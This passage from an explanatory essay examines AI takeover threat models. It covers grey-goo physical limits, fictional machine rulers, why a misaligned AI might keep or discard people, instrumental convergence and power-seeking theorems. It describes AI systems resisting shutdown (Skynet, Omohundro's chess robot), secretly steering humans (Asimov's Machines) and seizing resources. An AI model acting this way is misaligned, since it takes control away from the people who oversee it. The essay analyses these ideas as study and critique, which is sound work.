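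Scarce elements slow the copying further. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contain about 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but a human body contains only 0.2 per cent. A machine that had to wait for sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. Better designs could ease the shortage, so this limit is less strict than the one on energy.

The doubling calculation also assumes every machine always has food within reach. In a spreading patch, the machines in the middle are surrounded by other machines, so growth continues only at the edge. If the edge moves outwards at a steady speed, the area grows with the square of time, which is far slower than repeated doubling. Machines drifting on the wind from a single starting point would need about 30 days to reach the whole earth. Someone who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to about six hours, so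 distance offers less protection against an attack than against an accident.

Copying errors are harder to assess. If 16 per cent of new machines failed to work, the swarm would need about 57 rounds of copying instead of 50, which would delay it but not stop it. But in a machine of 70 million atoms, an error rate of one in a million would leave about 70 atoms out of place in every copy, and some of those errors could stop it working. Faster machines are more prone to errors because they run hotter. For one tiny force sensor, Freitas cites a 0.2 per cent chance of a false reading at room temperature and 3 per cent at about 230 °C. Errors that leave a machine working can produce the rivalries in Dneprov's story, where crabs stop collecting fresh metal and eat each other.

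Very slow swarms have a different problem, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that a swarm would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

### Speed against heat

Freitas's main result concerns waste heat. Building anything releases heat, and he uses Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. A swarm working across the whole earth warms the surface until the planet radiates the extra energy into space. The faster it works, the hotter the planet gets. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the swarm goes from half of the biosphere to all of it, at several average surface temperatures:

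| Average surface temperature | Warming in the model | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 4 °C | about 20 months |
| 27 °C | 19 °C | about 4 months |
| 47 °C | 39 °C | about 6 to 7 weeks |
| 100 °C | 92 °C | about 12 days |

A swarm that heated its surroundings to 100 °C would boil the water in its food. Freitas concluded that a swarm would need about 20 months to finish if it kept warming below 4 °C, roughly the level climate scientists could detect immediately at the time. A faster swarm would be detected sooner. He recommended that satellites continuously watch the earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and that governments ban experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves.

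The 20 months is a rough figure, and by Freitas's own numbers it could be too low or too high. It covers only the last doubling, and by his estimate the earlier doublings that heat also slows would take about another 20 months. But his times imply that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, while he puts the chemical energy in all living matter at only about 10²³ joules. A swarm with no other fuel would give off less heat, so it could work several times faster at the same temperature.

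More efficient machines would weaken the limit further. If building a kilogram released only 0.1 megajoules, which Drexler thought possible in principle, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that could come close. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

One of Freitas's scenarios gives much less warning. In theory, airborne machines could build themselves almost entirely from gases in the air and run on sunlight. After nearly two days they would dim the sun by 1 per cent, enough for existing instruments to detect, and about three and a half hours later they would blot it out. Freitas proposes detecting them much earlier with sensitive dust monitors and filtering them out with a fleet of machines that cannot copy themselves. People would have to develop and build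 that fleet in advance, so his reassurance depends on defenders who are prepared and have equally advanced technology.

### Factories that stay on the desk

By 2004, Drexler thought the scenario had become a distraction. He and Chris Phoenix had just published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained the paper's main argument to a general audience: making useful things with molecular machines doesn't require any machine that can live and multiply on its own, and systems without such machines are simpler and more efficient.

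A free-living replicator has to find food, digest many different materials, power itself, move around and carry a complete set of instructions. These requirements get in the way of making products such as computer chips. A desktop factory can receive purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Drexler imagined one with a fan and small rubber feet, unable to move by itself. It could still make the parts for a second factory, so production could grow quickly, but both factories would stop if somebody cut off their supplies. Manufacturers would have no reason to build a machine that could survive in a forest, which would be much harder.

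Drexler said he had sketched the worst case in 1986 because he feared that people would ignore the risks of nanotechnology in their enthusiasm for its benefits. He hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the field, or researchers to deny his original proposals to escape the association. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave out the dangers, but he wished he had chosen a less catchy name for the scenario. He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention.

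A runaway replicator would be useless in manufacturing, which is a strong argument against someone building one by accident. Freitas also thought that a machine able to eat the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build and was very unlikely to appear by chance. The manufacturing argument is much weaker against sabotage or war, because someone who wants a runaway replicator won't care whether it is useful in manufacturing. Drexler accepted that runaway replication breaks no physical law, and he thought the main danger was what people might choose to do with powerful technology in a competitive world. Some scientists, including the chemist Richard Smalley, doubted that anyone could build general-purpose molecular machines at all.

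### Physical limits and an AI system's choices

A swarm could not eat through solid rock to the earth's core, because the rock cannot power it, and it could not keep doubling for ever. It very probably could not consume all life within days while staying cool enough to escape notice. Small machines that copy themselves are possible, since bacteria already do this, and it may be possible to build artificial ones that damage or destroy much of the living world over months or years. Nobody has built such a machine, and Freitas's numbers are for hypothetical designs.

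An AI system with a misaligned goal might still use a swarm, but Phoenix and Drexler's point about incentives would often apply to it too. A system with the goal of making paperclips would make them more reliably with factories it could direct than with billions of independent foragers, whose copying errors might turn them into competitors. People who could still interfere would also notice the swarm's heat.

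A system that aimed to remove people would not need to convert the biosphere. Freitas considered an attack in which machines multiply quietly to a modest number, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. The slow, hot final doublings would never happen, so defenders would have to find the machines during the quiet stage. The attack would still require a first replicator, and how to build one is an unsolved problem. For most other goals, an AI system would have an easier route in a growing industrial economy run by robots, which people might willingly help build.

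## Why do fictional machines build kingdoms and keep people?

In many stories, the machines win and then rule, rather than consuming everything as a swarm does. They hold territory, give orders and decide what happens to the people who live there. A human conqueror has to leave some of the conquered alive because he needs taxes, soldiers and farmhands. It is much less obvious why a machine would keep people, and the reasons differ widely between stories.

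### Conquerors and their captives

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer deep in the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other side's territory. The governments restore the link, but too late to save a Siberian town.

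Colossus, like its builders, wants to end war. Its designer, Charles Forbin, realizes that its only real power is its control of the missiles, so the American and Soviet governments secretly start replacing the detonators with fakes. Colossus sees this and sets off two missiles, killing thousands. It offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It keeps people because its task is to maintain peace among them, and because it needs them to do physical work. Soviet agents murder the designer of Guardian, the Soviet computer, on Colossus's orders, and workers will build Colossus a larger home on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants will have to leave.

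Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), is another American defence computer. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says it saw all people, not only the enemy, as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Its motive is clearer in *Terminator 2* (1991), where it goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August, and attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down. It targets Russia because it expects Russia to strike back at the United States, where its operators are.

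Skynet's motive of staying in operation is quite close to the technical accounts, which treat self-preservation as a standard instrumental goal. Its later conduct is harder to defend. It fights over the ruins for about three decades and loses in 2029. It also keeps some survivors as slaves to load the bodies of the others, although its factories can build walking, talking robots and could presumably build a machine to do the loading.

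The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, absorb the people they conquer. They are part flesh and part machine, with minds joined in a single Collective, and their declared aim is perfection. In the later stories, they inject captives with microscopic machines that rebuild the body and connect the mind to the Collective. When they take the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard, they gain his knowledge of his fleet's strategy, and one Borg ship then destroys an armada. But they ignore anyone too weak to threaten them, and they consider one species, the Kazon, not worth absorbing.

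The Borg have a better reason than Skynet to take captives, because they gain the skills and knowledge of the people they absorb. But they are a poor example of an AI takeover, because those people become part of the collective in charge.

### Could people power the machines?

In *The Matrix*, people spend their lives in pods. A simulated world keeps them quiet while the machines draw energy from their bodies. *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of nine animated shorts, explains how this came about. Robots serve people contentedly until 2090, when one called B1-66ER kills an owner who means to destroy it, and pleads self-defence. It loses the case, and governments start destroying robots everywhere. The survivors set up a country in the desert, Zero One, whose industry is so good that the human economies collapse.

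Zero One has ordinary reasons for being a state. Its founders need somewhere safe to live, they sell what they make, and they apply to join the United Nations. The human nations reject them, blockade them and finally bomb them. When humans start losing the war, they blacken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and the machines use people, once their masters and later their customers, as fuel instead.

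People are a very poor source of energy. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts, and gives off nearly all of it as heat. That is roughly the power of an old-fashioned light bulb. In *The Matrix*, the rebel leader Morpheus says each human body produces over 25,000 British thermal units of heat, but he doesn't say over what period. At 97 watts, a body would take a little more than three days to give off that much.

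Turning this heat into electricity is the main difficulty. An engine gets work out of heat as it flows from something hot to something cold, and the largest fraction that any engine can convert is

1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature),

with both temperatures in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. The body is at 37 °C, or 310 K. If the surroundings are at 20 °C, or 293 K, the fraction is 1 − 293/310, about 5.5 per cent. An ideal engine would therefore recover about 5 watts per person, enough to charge a phone slowly, and a real one would recover less. Eight billion people would supply about 42 gigawatts, which is little more than 1 per cent of the electricity the world uses today.

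The machines would get more electricity by burning the food than by feeding it to people. A power station that turned 40 per cent of the energy in one person's food into electricity would produce 39 watts, about seven times as much as an engine running on that person's body heat. The engine would work better on a dark, frozen planet, but even at −20 °C its theoretical maximum is only 18 watts.

The machines also have to feed their prisoners. Nothing grows under a black sky, so they would have to make food with energy they could have used directly. Morpheus says they feed the dead to the living, but even if a body held 150,000 kilocalories, it would feed one person for only 75 days. He also mentions that the machines have a form of fusion, in which case the prisoners drain their power supply. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, compares the human body's electrical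 output to a potato's and adds that people cost a lot more to farm.

### Eighteen machines divide the earth

*Reign of Steel* (1997), David Pulver's setting for the role-playing game GURPS, describes a more careful takeover. In 2031 a supercomputer in Manila becomes self-aware, names itself Overmind, and concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years. To survive, it decides to cause the destruction sooner and manage it. It awakens other computers around the world, and together they release engineered diseases. They then "discover" cures for some milder ones, tell their owners they could do better with more resources, and use those resources to make worse diseases. As workers and soldiers die, people build automated factories and weapons to replace them. The machines wait until 2034 to begin open war, when about two thirds of humanity is dead and the equipment they need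 already exists.

The winners then disagree about what to do with the survivors and the planet. They avoid a second war by signing a treaty that divides the earth and its surroundings into 18 zones, each under one AI named after its base. Their policies towards people have little in common:

| AI | What it wants | What it does with people |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | To leave the solar system in a starship | Uses them as slaves in its factories |
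| Moscow | Information, including the contents of surviving libraries and museums | Employs them to help preserve it |
| Brisbane | To explore obscure branches of science | Experiments on them |
| Caracas | A healthy natural world | Tries to breed animals that could replace them |
| London | Nobody knows | Ignores them if they leave it alone |
| Washington | Unclear | Lets them think that it is their tame computer |
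| Mexico City | An end to all organic life | Kills them |

Players need places to hide and rulers to bargain with, which may explain some of this variety. But unlike a film with a single machine, the game can show that what happens to people after a takeover depends on the winner's final goal. Rivalry between the machines matters too. Some of the AIs secretly help human resistance fighters in a neighbour's zone, so people who would otherwise be useless to them are valuable as allies.

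### Servants who take charge

Other machines come to rule without a war. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. He finds a new shop staffed by sleek black machines called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for nothing. Within days they have replaced the police and the bank tellers, and Underhill is out of business.

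The humanoids' directive is both to obey people and to guard them, but they put guarding first. They forbid any activity that carries a risk of injury and watch everyone closely, which leaves people almost nothing to do. If someone resists, the humanoids operate on his brain to make him happy.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. One of his scientific discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed robots that no one could ever use for bad purposes. He succeeded, so nobody can correct them either, including Sledge himself. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' central planet and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up with no memory of his past and says he is content. They drive Underhill home, and he sits in the car with folded hands.

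Williamson wrote the story just after the atomic bombings of Japan, with in mind inventions that people make with good intentions and later regret. In 1991 he also saw his own childhood in it. He had spent his first years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother, terrified of the surroundings, kept him too long in a crib. He loved the people who confined him and could not hate them. The humanoids also mean well, so a victim has nobody to blame, which may be why they are so much more disturbing than Skynet.

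The machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are gentler still. In 2052, four computers called the Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small errors in their work that should be impossible. The errors turn out to have damaged the careers and companies of people in the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine movement. Byerley thinks the Society is sabotaging the Machines by disobeying their instructions, and he wants to suppress it.

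Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this law from individuals to humanity. They conclude that humanity would suffer without them, so they move their opponents out of positions of influence, doing each as little harm as possible. They keep this secret because knowing it would upset people.

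This is already an AI takeover, and the elected head of the world government discovers it only by investigating odd production figures. Calvin is not worried. She argues that humanity never controlled its future, because economic forces and the struggle for resources always decided it, and that the Machines at least manage those forces well.

Her argument overlooks that people can learn to resist a drought or a slump, whereas the Machines notice resistance and arrange for it to fail. If the Machines have misjudged what is good for humanity, nobody can change their minds. Gradual disempowerment could produce a similar loss of control without a hidden planner.

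The humanoids, Asimov's Machines and Colossus all keep people because their goals are about people. A machine with such a goal will keep people even when it no longer needs their help, but it could meet the goal by giving them lives that few would choose.

### What use would an AI system have for people?

If an AI system has a misaligned goal that isn't about people, they can matter to it only as a means or an obstacle. At first they would be a very important means, because people make, install and repair the chips that today's AI systems run on, and supply the electricity. A system also cannot own land or sign a lease in its own name, so it needs a person or company to do so. Above all, it needs people's cooperation, because alarmed officials, engineers and soldiers could still stop it. It therefore has good reason to be helpful, as the player is early in *Universal Paperclips*.

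These uses are temporary. Human labour loses its value to the system once robots can build and repair other robots more cheaply than people can. Legal standing matters only while courts can enforce rulings against the system, and cooperation matters only while people can obstruct it. After that, people mostly occupy land and use energy. Eden finds that nearly all serious accounts of the risk describe a system that is indifferent to people rather than malicious, and such a system would not set anything aside for them.

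Slavery is therefore plausible only for a transitional period. A fit labourer can sustain about 75 watts of useful work through an eight-hour day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, which an electric motor can deliver for about ten cents' worth of electricity. Human skill and education are worth far more than muscle, but only until machines have equivalent skills. Slaves also need guards, and they may revolt.

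One of several arguments that a system might keep people anyway is that it could gain by trading with them. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, a result known as comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 circuit boards or sort 100 boxes of scrap, while a person can make one board or sort ten boxes. For each box the machine sorts, it makes one fewer board. If it instead gives the person half a board to sort each box, it saves half a board per box, and the person gets five boards an hour instead of making one.

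The arithmetic is right, but the person may not be able to live on five boards an hour. The argument from comparative advantage also depends on each side respecting the other's property. If the land and energy that keep one person alive could support a second machine, the first machine gains more by taking them than by trading. Horses had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Trade would protect people only if they kept enough power to defend what they own, or if the machine had some other reason not to take it.

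A machine might also keep people for the information they provide. They are the only known species to have developed advanced technology, and a system that expected to meet others elsewhere in the universe might want to understand how such species behave. Killing everyone would be hard to reverse, so a cautious system might put it off in case people turned out to be useful. This is a reason to preserve some people but not to leave eight billion of them free, since detailed records and a small captive population might be enough. Moscow's interest in libraries helps preserve books, but a machine's curiosity can also be terrible for the people it studies, as Brisbane's is.

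The most promising possibility is that the system cares about people a little. Language models learn from human writing, so even a system with the wrong main goal might retain some regard for people. Slight regard could be enough for it to spare them, because the earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. A system that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

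Before a system had spread into space, the earth would be all it had, and sparing it would mean giving up a large share of its resources. A system with no regard for people would have no reason to give up even a tiny share. A system's regard might also take the wrong form. The humanoids care about human safety above everything, and Caracas values living things so much that it wants to replace people with better ones. So whether a system would spare people, and on what terms, depends on what training puts into it and whether the result is close enough to what people would want for themselves.

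### Why writers prefer kings and long wars

Fictional machines keep prisoners, miss their targets and leave a resistance alive because the plot needs human characters who can still do something. If a machine killed everyone in an afternoon, there would be nobody left for the story to follow. Bostrom calls this tendency to favour scenarios that make a good plot "good-story bias".

Writers also turn fictional machines into individual characters. The Borg began as a collective with no leader, which was a large part of what made them frightening. When Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore wrote *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), they started with ordinary drones but found that the heroes needed someone to talk to, so they invented a Borg Queen. At first she seemed to express the Collective's shared mind, but in later television episodes she gives it orders. Skynet is an unseen computer in the first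 *Terminator* film, but Helena Bonham Carter plays it on a screen in the 2009 film and Matt Smith plays it in person in the 2015 one. The shared mind and the computer network both became rulers, for reasons unrelated to how a machine would organise itself.

Editors and studios often want the fight to be winnable too. Williamson's first story about the humanoids ends in complete defeat for humanity. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, then prompted him to write a longer version that ends with mental powers defeating the robots. *Colossus* is an exception, closing with the computer's prediction that Forbin will come to love it and Forbin's answer, "Never!" It did badly in cinemas, though one film's takings are weak evidence of what audiences will accept.

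Robot stories also appeal to writers as a way to discuss slavery. Imagined machines were servants long before Čapek's robots. A report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces ideas about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the smith god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak. In *The Animatrix*, the prosecution argues that the robot B1-66ER is property and that owners may destroy their property. The robot's lawyer quotes the Dred Scott judgment of 1857, in which the United States Supreme Court denied citizenship to Black Americans. The audience is supposed to side with the robot, so the robot must resent its treatment and fear death as a person would. The parallel with slavery therefore requires the humanlike motives that technical accounts reject.

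Stories of machine rule also borrow much from the history of empire. The Borg tell their victims, "Your culture will adapt to service us", which is roughly what colonial governments told the people they ruled. The treaty in *Reign of Steel* resembles the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where European powers agreed rules for claiming African land without any African representatives present. In such stories, a mostly Western audience imagines being colonized. They are often good stories about conquest, but their lessons about it come from human history.

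Scholars who study stories about AI put more weight on hope. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, sorts 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four pairs of a hope and the fear that goes with it. The difference between the hope and the fear in each pair is whether people have control. The hope for a much longer life comes with a fear of losing one's identity, which fits the Borg. The hope for a life free of work comes with a fear of becoming redundant, as Underhill does. People hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that they will then have no need of one another, as in *The Matrix*, where each prisoner is alone in a pod with a pleasant illusion. People also hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them, as Colossus and Skynet do.

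The pairs help to explain why so many fictional tyrants start as servants or weapons, and they suggest that writers choose their machines to fit a human wish. Hermann (2020) warned about such stories in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, and she argued in a later essay that films make AI humanlike because drama for a human audience requires it, regardless of what the technology can do. On this view, it is a mistake to criticise *The Matrix* for bad engineering and a worse mistake to treat it as a forecast.

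It also matters whose wishes and fears these are. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler grants that dystopias can be fun but points out that young white men write most of these stories, largely for one another. In the same article, Dihal calls Asimov's Laws a storytelling device. Asimov needed rules that sounded safe and could go wrong in interesting ways, and "The Evitable Conflict" is one of the resulting stories.

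Dihal also explains humanlike machines in a way that does not depend on plot. In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal argued that our hopes for AI require us to imagine machines with human qualities, and that these qualities would leave the machines free to refuse us. This is convincing for a robot companion or nurse, which would have to understand people to do its job. It is less convincing for a factory or a missile system, since the autofacs in Dick's story refuse to stop despite having hardly any human qualities.

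## Why might an AI system with a misaligned goal want resources, and when would it stop?

The factories in "Autofac" keep going because their builders gave them a bad stopping rule. Researchers who worry about AI takeover make a broader claim that almost any goal can give a capable system reason to gather resources and to resist people who try to stop it. In a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro applied this to a robot that only plays chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). The robot can't win games while its power is off, so it has reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computers would improve its play, so it has reason to break into other people's. Unless somebody designs it very carefully, he said, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, calls such tendencies "drives", meaning only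 that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip machine to show that a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, need not have human motives. The example appears in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. In the same passage, he also described a superintelligence that serves humanity with no desire to revolt. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers builds the paperclip machine by mistake. Bostrom still concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, partly because it could protect them from the military use of nanotechnology.

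### The argument in steps

Bostrom gave the reasoning its standard form in 2012, in "The Superintelligent Will". Put together with the earlier papers, it runs as follows:

1. A system can be very capable and have almost any final goal.
2. By mistake, developers build a very capable system with a final goal they did not intend.
3. The system chooses whatever actions best serve that goal.
4. Whatever the goal is, the system will probably achieve more of it by staying in operation, keeping the same goal, and gaining knowledge, technology and resources.
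5. The system therefore pursues these things whenever they bring more than they cost, as measured by its own goal.
6. People use land, energy and materials that the system could use, and they may try to switch it off. If it is powerful enough, it takes what they have and stops them from interfering.

The conclusion is only as good as the weakest step, and critics have attacked nearly all of them.

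### Can a very intelligent system have a stupid goal?

Step 1 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve harmful goals as well as helpful ones. The name comes from geometry, where the axes of a graph are orthogonal, or at right angles, and a point can move along one without moving along the other.

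Bostrom gives two reasons why a very intelligent machine might keep making paperclips, though many people feel it would notice that the goal is pointless. The first draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anybody to act without some desire. A machine could believe that its goal is pointless and have no desire to do anything about it. The second reason doesn't depend on Hume. Even if anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it, a system could be brilliant at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed for that understanding.

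He borrows an example from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it.

The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones real developers will produce. In 2012 Bostrom added that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than humanlike values. That was reasonable when people expected to program goals by hand, but it is much less clear for language models because they learn from human writing.

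### Five things that help with almost any goal

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals that systems with different final goals might share, though each has exceptions: preserving themselves, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

A system has reason to preserve itself if its goal concerns the future and it expects to help achieve that goal. Software that can copy itself might have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

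A system has reason to keep its current goal because it will stop working towards that goal if it later wants something else. In 2003 Bostrom found this reassuring, since a machine that cared about people would not turn itself into one that didn't. In unusual cases a system would change its own goals. For instance, it might take on a lasting commitment to keep promises so that others could safely make deals with it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the whole idea that a system has reason to keep its goals, on the ground that dropping a goal is not a mistake in how an agent pursues it. That may be right about whether the agent is irrational after the change, but before the change it still has the old goal, and a plan to drop that goal usually looks bad by the goal's own standard.

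Better thinking is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology is also worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to develop it.

Resources are useful for almost anything physical, and Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to expect a machine to want only a modest amount. People gather wealth partly for status. A machine with no rivals would have no use for status, but it could still use matter and energy to run faster, build backups or defend what it has.

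### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the examples with mathematics. In their model, the world is a set of states, and an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy, meaning a rule for acting, is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. Here is a small case:

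```
Start ---> Off
Start ---> On ---> Workshop
           On ---> Library
```

An agent that goes to Off stays there forever, while one that goes to On can choose between the workshop and the library, and then stays in whichever it chose.

"Power" in this model is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in Off gets Off's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in On can pick the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, so On has more power than Off. With ten rooms to choose from instead of two, its power would be 10/11.

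The full definition is

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent discounts later rewards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front rescales the result to a single reward. In Off, an agent that gets r at every step collects r ÷ (1 − γ) in total. Subtracting r leaves rγ ÷ (1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r, which averages 1/2.

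Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. They use "most reward functions" to mean most of these shuffles, and they did not survey the goals that real systems have. Suppose the numbers for Off, the workshop and the library are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent is so patient that only its final location matters. Off has the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so going to On is optimal in four of the six.

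The general proof uses swaps. If a shuffle makes Off the best choice, exchanging the rewards of Off and the workshop produces a shuffle that makes On the best choice. Each shuffle that favors Off therefore has its own matching shuffle that favors On, so Off can never be best in more shuffles than On. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If rewards were assigned to the game's states at random, most assignments would make it optimal for Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, because death is a single state and there are thousands of others to end up in.

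The proof needs some strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally and see the whole state of a world that has a finite number of possible states. The options after one choice must include a copy of the options after the other, and switching off must leave the agent with no further options. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

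More power isn't always worth seeking, either. Most airline passengers would rather fly direct than connect through a hub, even though the hub offers more destinations. In another small world in the paper, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the move towards greater power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

### When more stops being worth it

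Suppose a task is worth 1 to a system if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With R units of resources, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−R), where e is about 2.718. One unit gives a 63 per cent chance, two give 86 per cent and three give 95 per cent, so each unit helps less than the one before. If every unit costs c, measured on the same scale as the task, the system's expected gain is

1 − e^(−R) − cR.

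Increasing R raises the chance of success at the rate e^(−R) but also causes a loss at the rate c. The system should therefore continue until e^(−R) falls to c, at R = ln(1/c), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Cost per unit (c) | Best amount (R) | Chance of success | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.007 |
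| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 99.9999% | 0.00001 |

This system is a maximiser, and it stops. Even when resources become a thousand times cheaper, it wants only 6.9 more units.

Now suppose that each unit of resources brings in the same value, v, and that acquiring it uses up c. The expected gain from R units is (v − c) × R. If v is greater than c, another unit is worth acquiring however many the system already has. The system will continue until resources run out, c rises to v, or somebody stops it. A paperclip maximiser is in this position as long as each new mine yields more paperclips than it uses up.

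Two cautions apply to the reassuring case. First, c includes only costs to the system, so if the system's goal gives no weight to people, c leaves out the harm it does to them. Second, the formula doesn't fix the size of a unit, so 4.6 units could be 4.6 racks of computers or 4.6 power grids.

### A thousand paperclips, please

Capping the goal seems like an obvious fix. The captain in the salt-mill tale should have asked for one shipload of salt, and the owner of a paperclip machine could ask for 1,000 clips. Bostrom answers this proposal in a footnote about a machine whose goal is to make 32 clips.

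Suppose the machine has made its 1,000 paperclips, counted them, and concluded that there is a 1 per cent chance of a mistake. A second, independent count that would miss only one mistake in a hundred cuts that chance to 0.01 per cent, and a third cuts it to 0.0001 per cent. The chance never reaches zero, so a system that maximises the probability of having 1,000 clips always gains a little from another check, even though the number of clips is capped. It could also gain from better sensors or a stronger lock on the warehouse.

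This happens when c is zero in the formula. Bostrom says the machine carries on only if there is no relevant cost and nothing better to do. Even a small cost restores a stopping point, but a goal of "1,000 paperclips" includes no such cost unless somebody adds one.

A satisficer can stop acquiring resources once it has enough for an acceptable plan. If its goal is to make 1,000 paperclips and it accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success, 4.6 units of resources are enough. But that rule doesn't require a small plan. Covering a continent with paperclip factories also meets the threshold. A satisficer that considers modest plans first will probably choose one, but one that considers plans in a strange order may not. If its designers demand a failure rate of one in a billion, it needs nearly 21 units. They would do better to combine a threshold with a preference for using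 less.

### What total conversion would take

An AI system could do terrible harm with a limited appetite. To turn the whole world into paperclips, or into anything else, it would need all of the following:

- An insatiable goal, which can be a goal of more paperclips or of more certainty about a few.
- A long horizon. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only keep the owner waiting.
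- Cheap expansion. A machine that has to pay heavily for each new mine or rocket may find that it isn't worth it.
- No competing value strong enough to hold it back.
- No effective opposition, whether from people or from other machines.

Bostrom thinks expansion would take very few resources with mature technology, since a machine would have to launch only one self-replicating probe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet might then send probes to other stars for materials to build computers and defences. Simple impatience wouldn't prevent this, because a machine that gives little weight to what happens in a hundred million years gives equally little weight to the resources needed to launch a probe then. He is much less confident about machines with rivals of similar power, since a latecomer might find that others have already taken everything within reach.

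*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that gives the exact strength a competing value needs to stop a machine from taking resources. The universe consists of regions, and the machine can move resources between them. If it is indifferent to what happens in a region, it will take the region's resources whenever it can use them elsewhere. If it does care about the region, it will still take resources from it when it can gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there, by its own standards. A machine that cares a little about people would therefore leave their resources alone only if it had little to gain by taking them.

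Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds this true but not very informative. He compares it to his own indifference to coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. Developers would choose how much weight the machine gives to each region, and if they gave the human region a high weight, then by the same theorem the machine would move resources towards people. The model doesn't show whether developers will succeed in doing that, which is the difficult part.

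### Does a capable system have to maximise anything?

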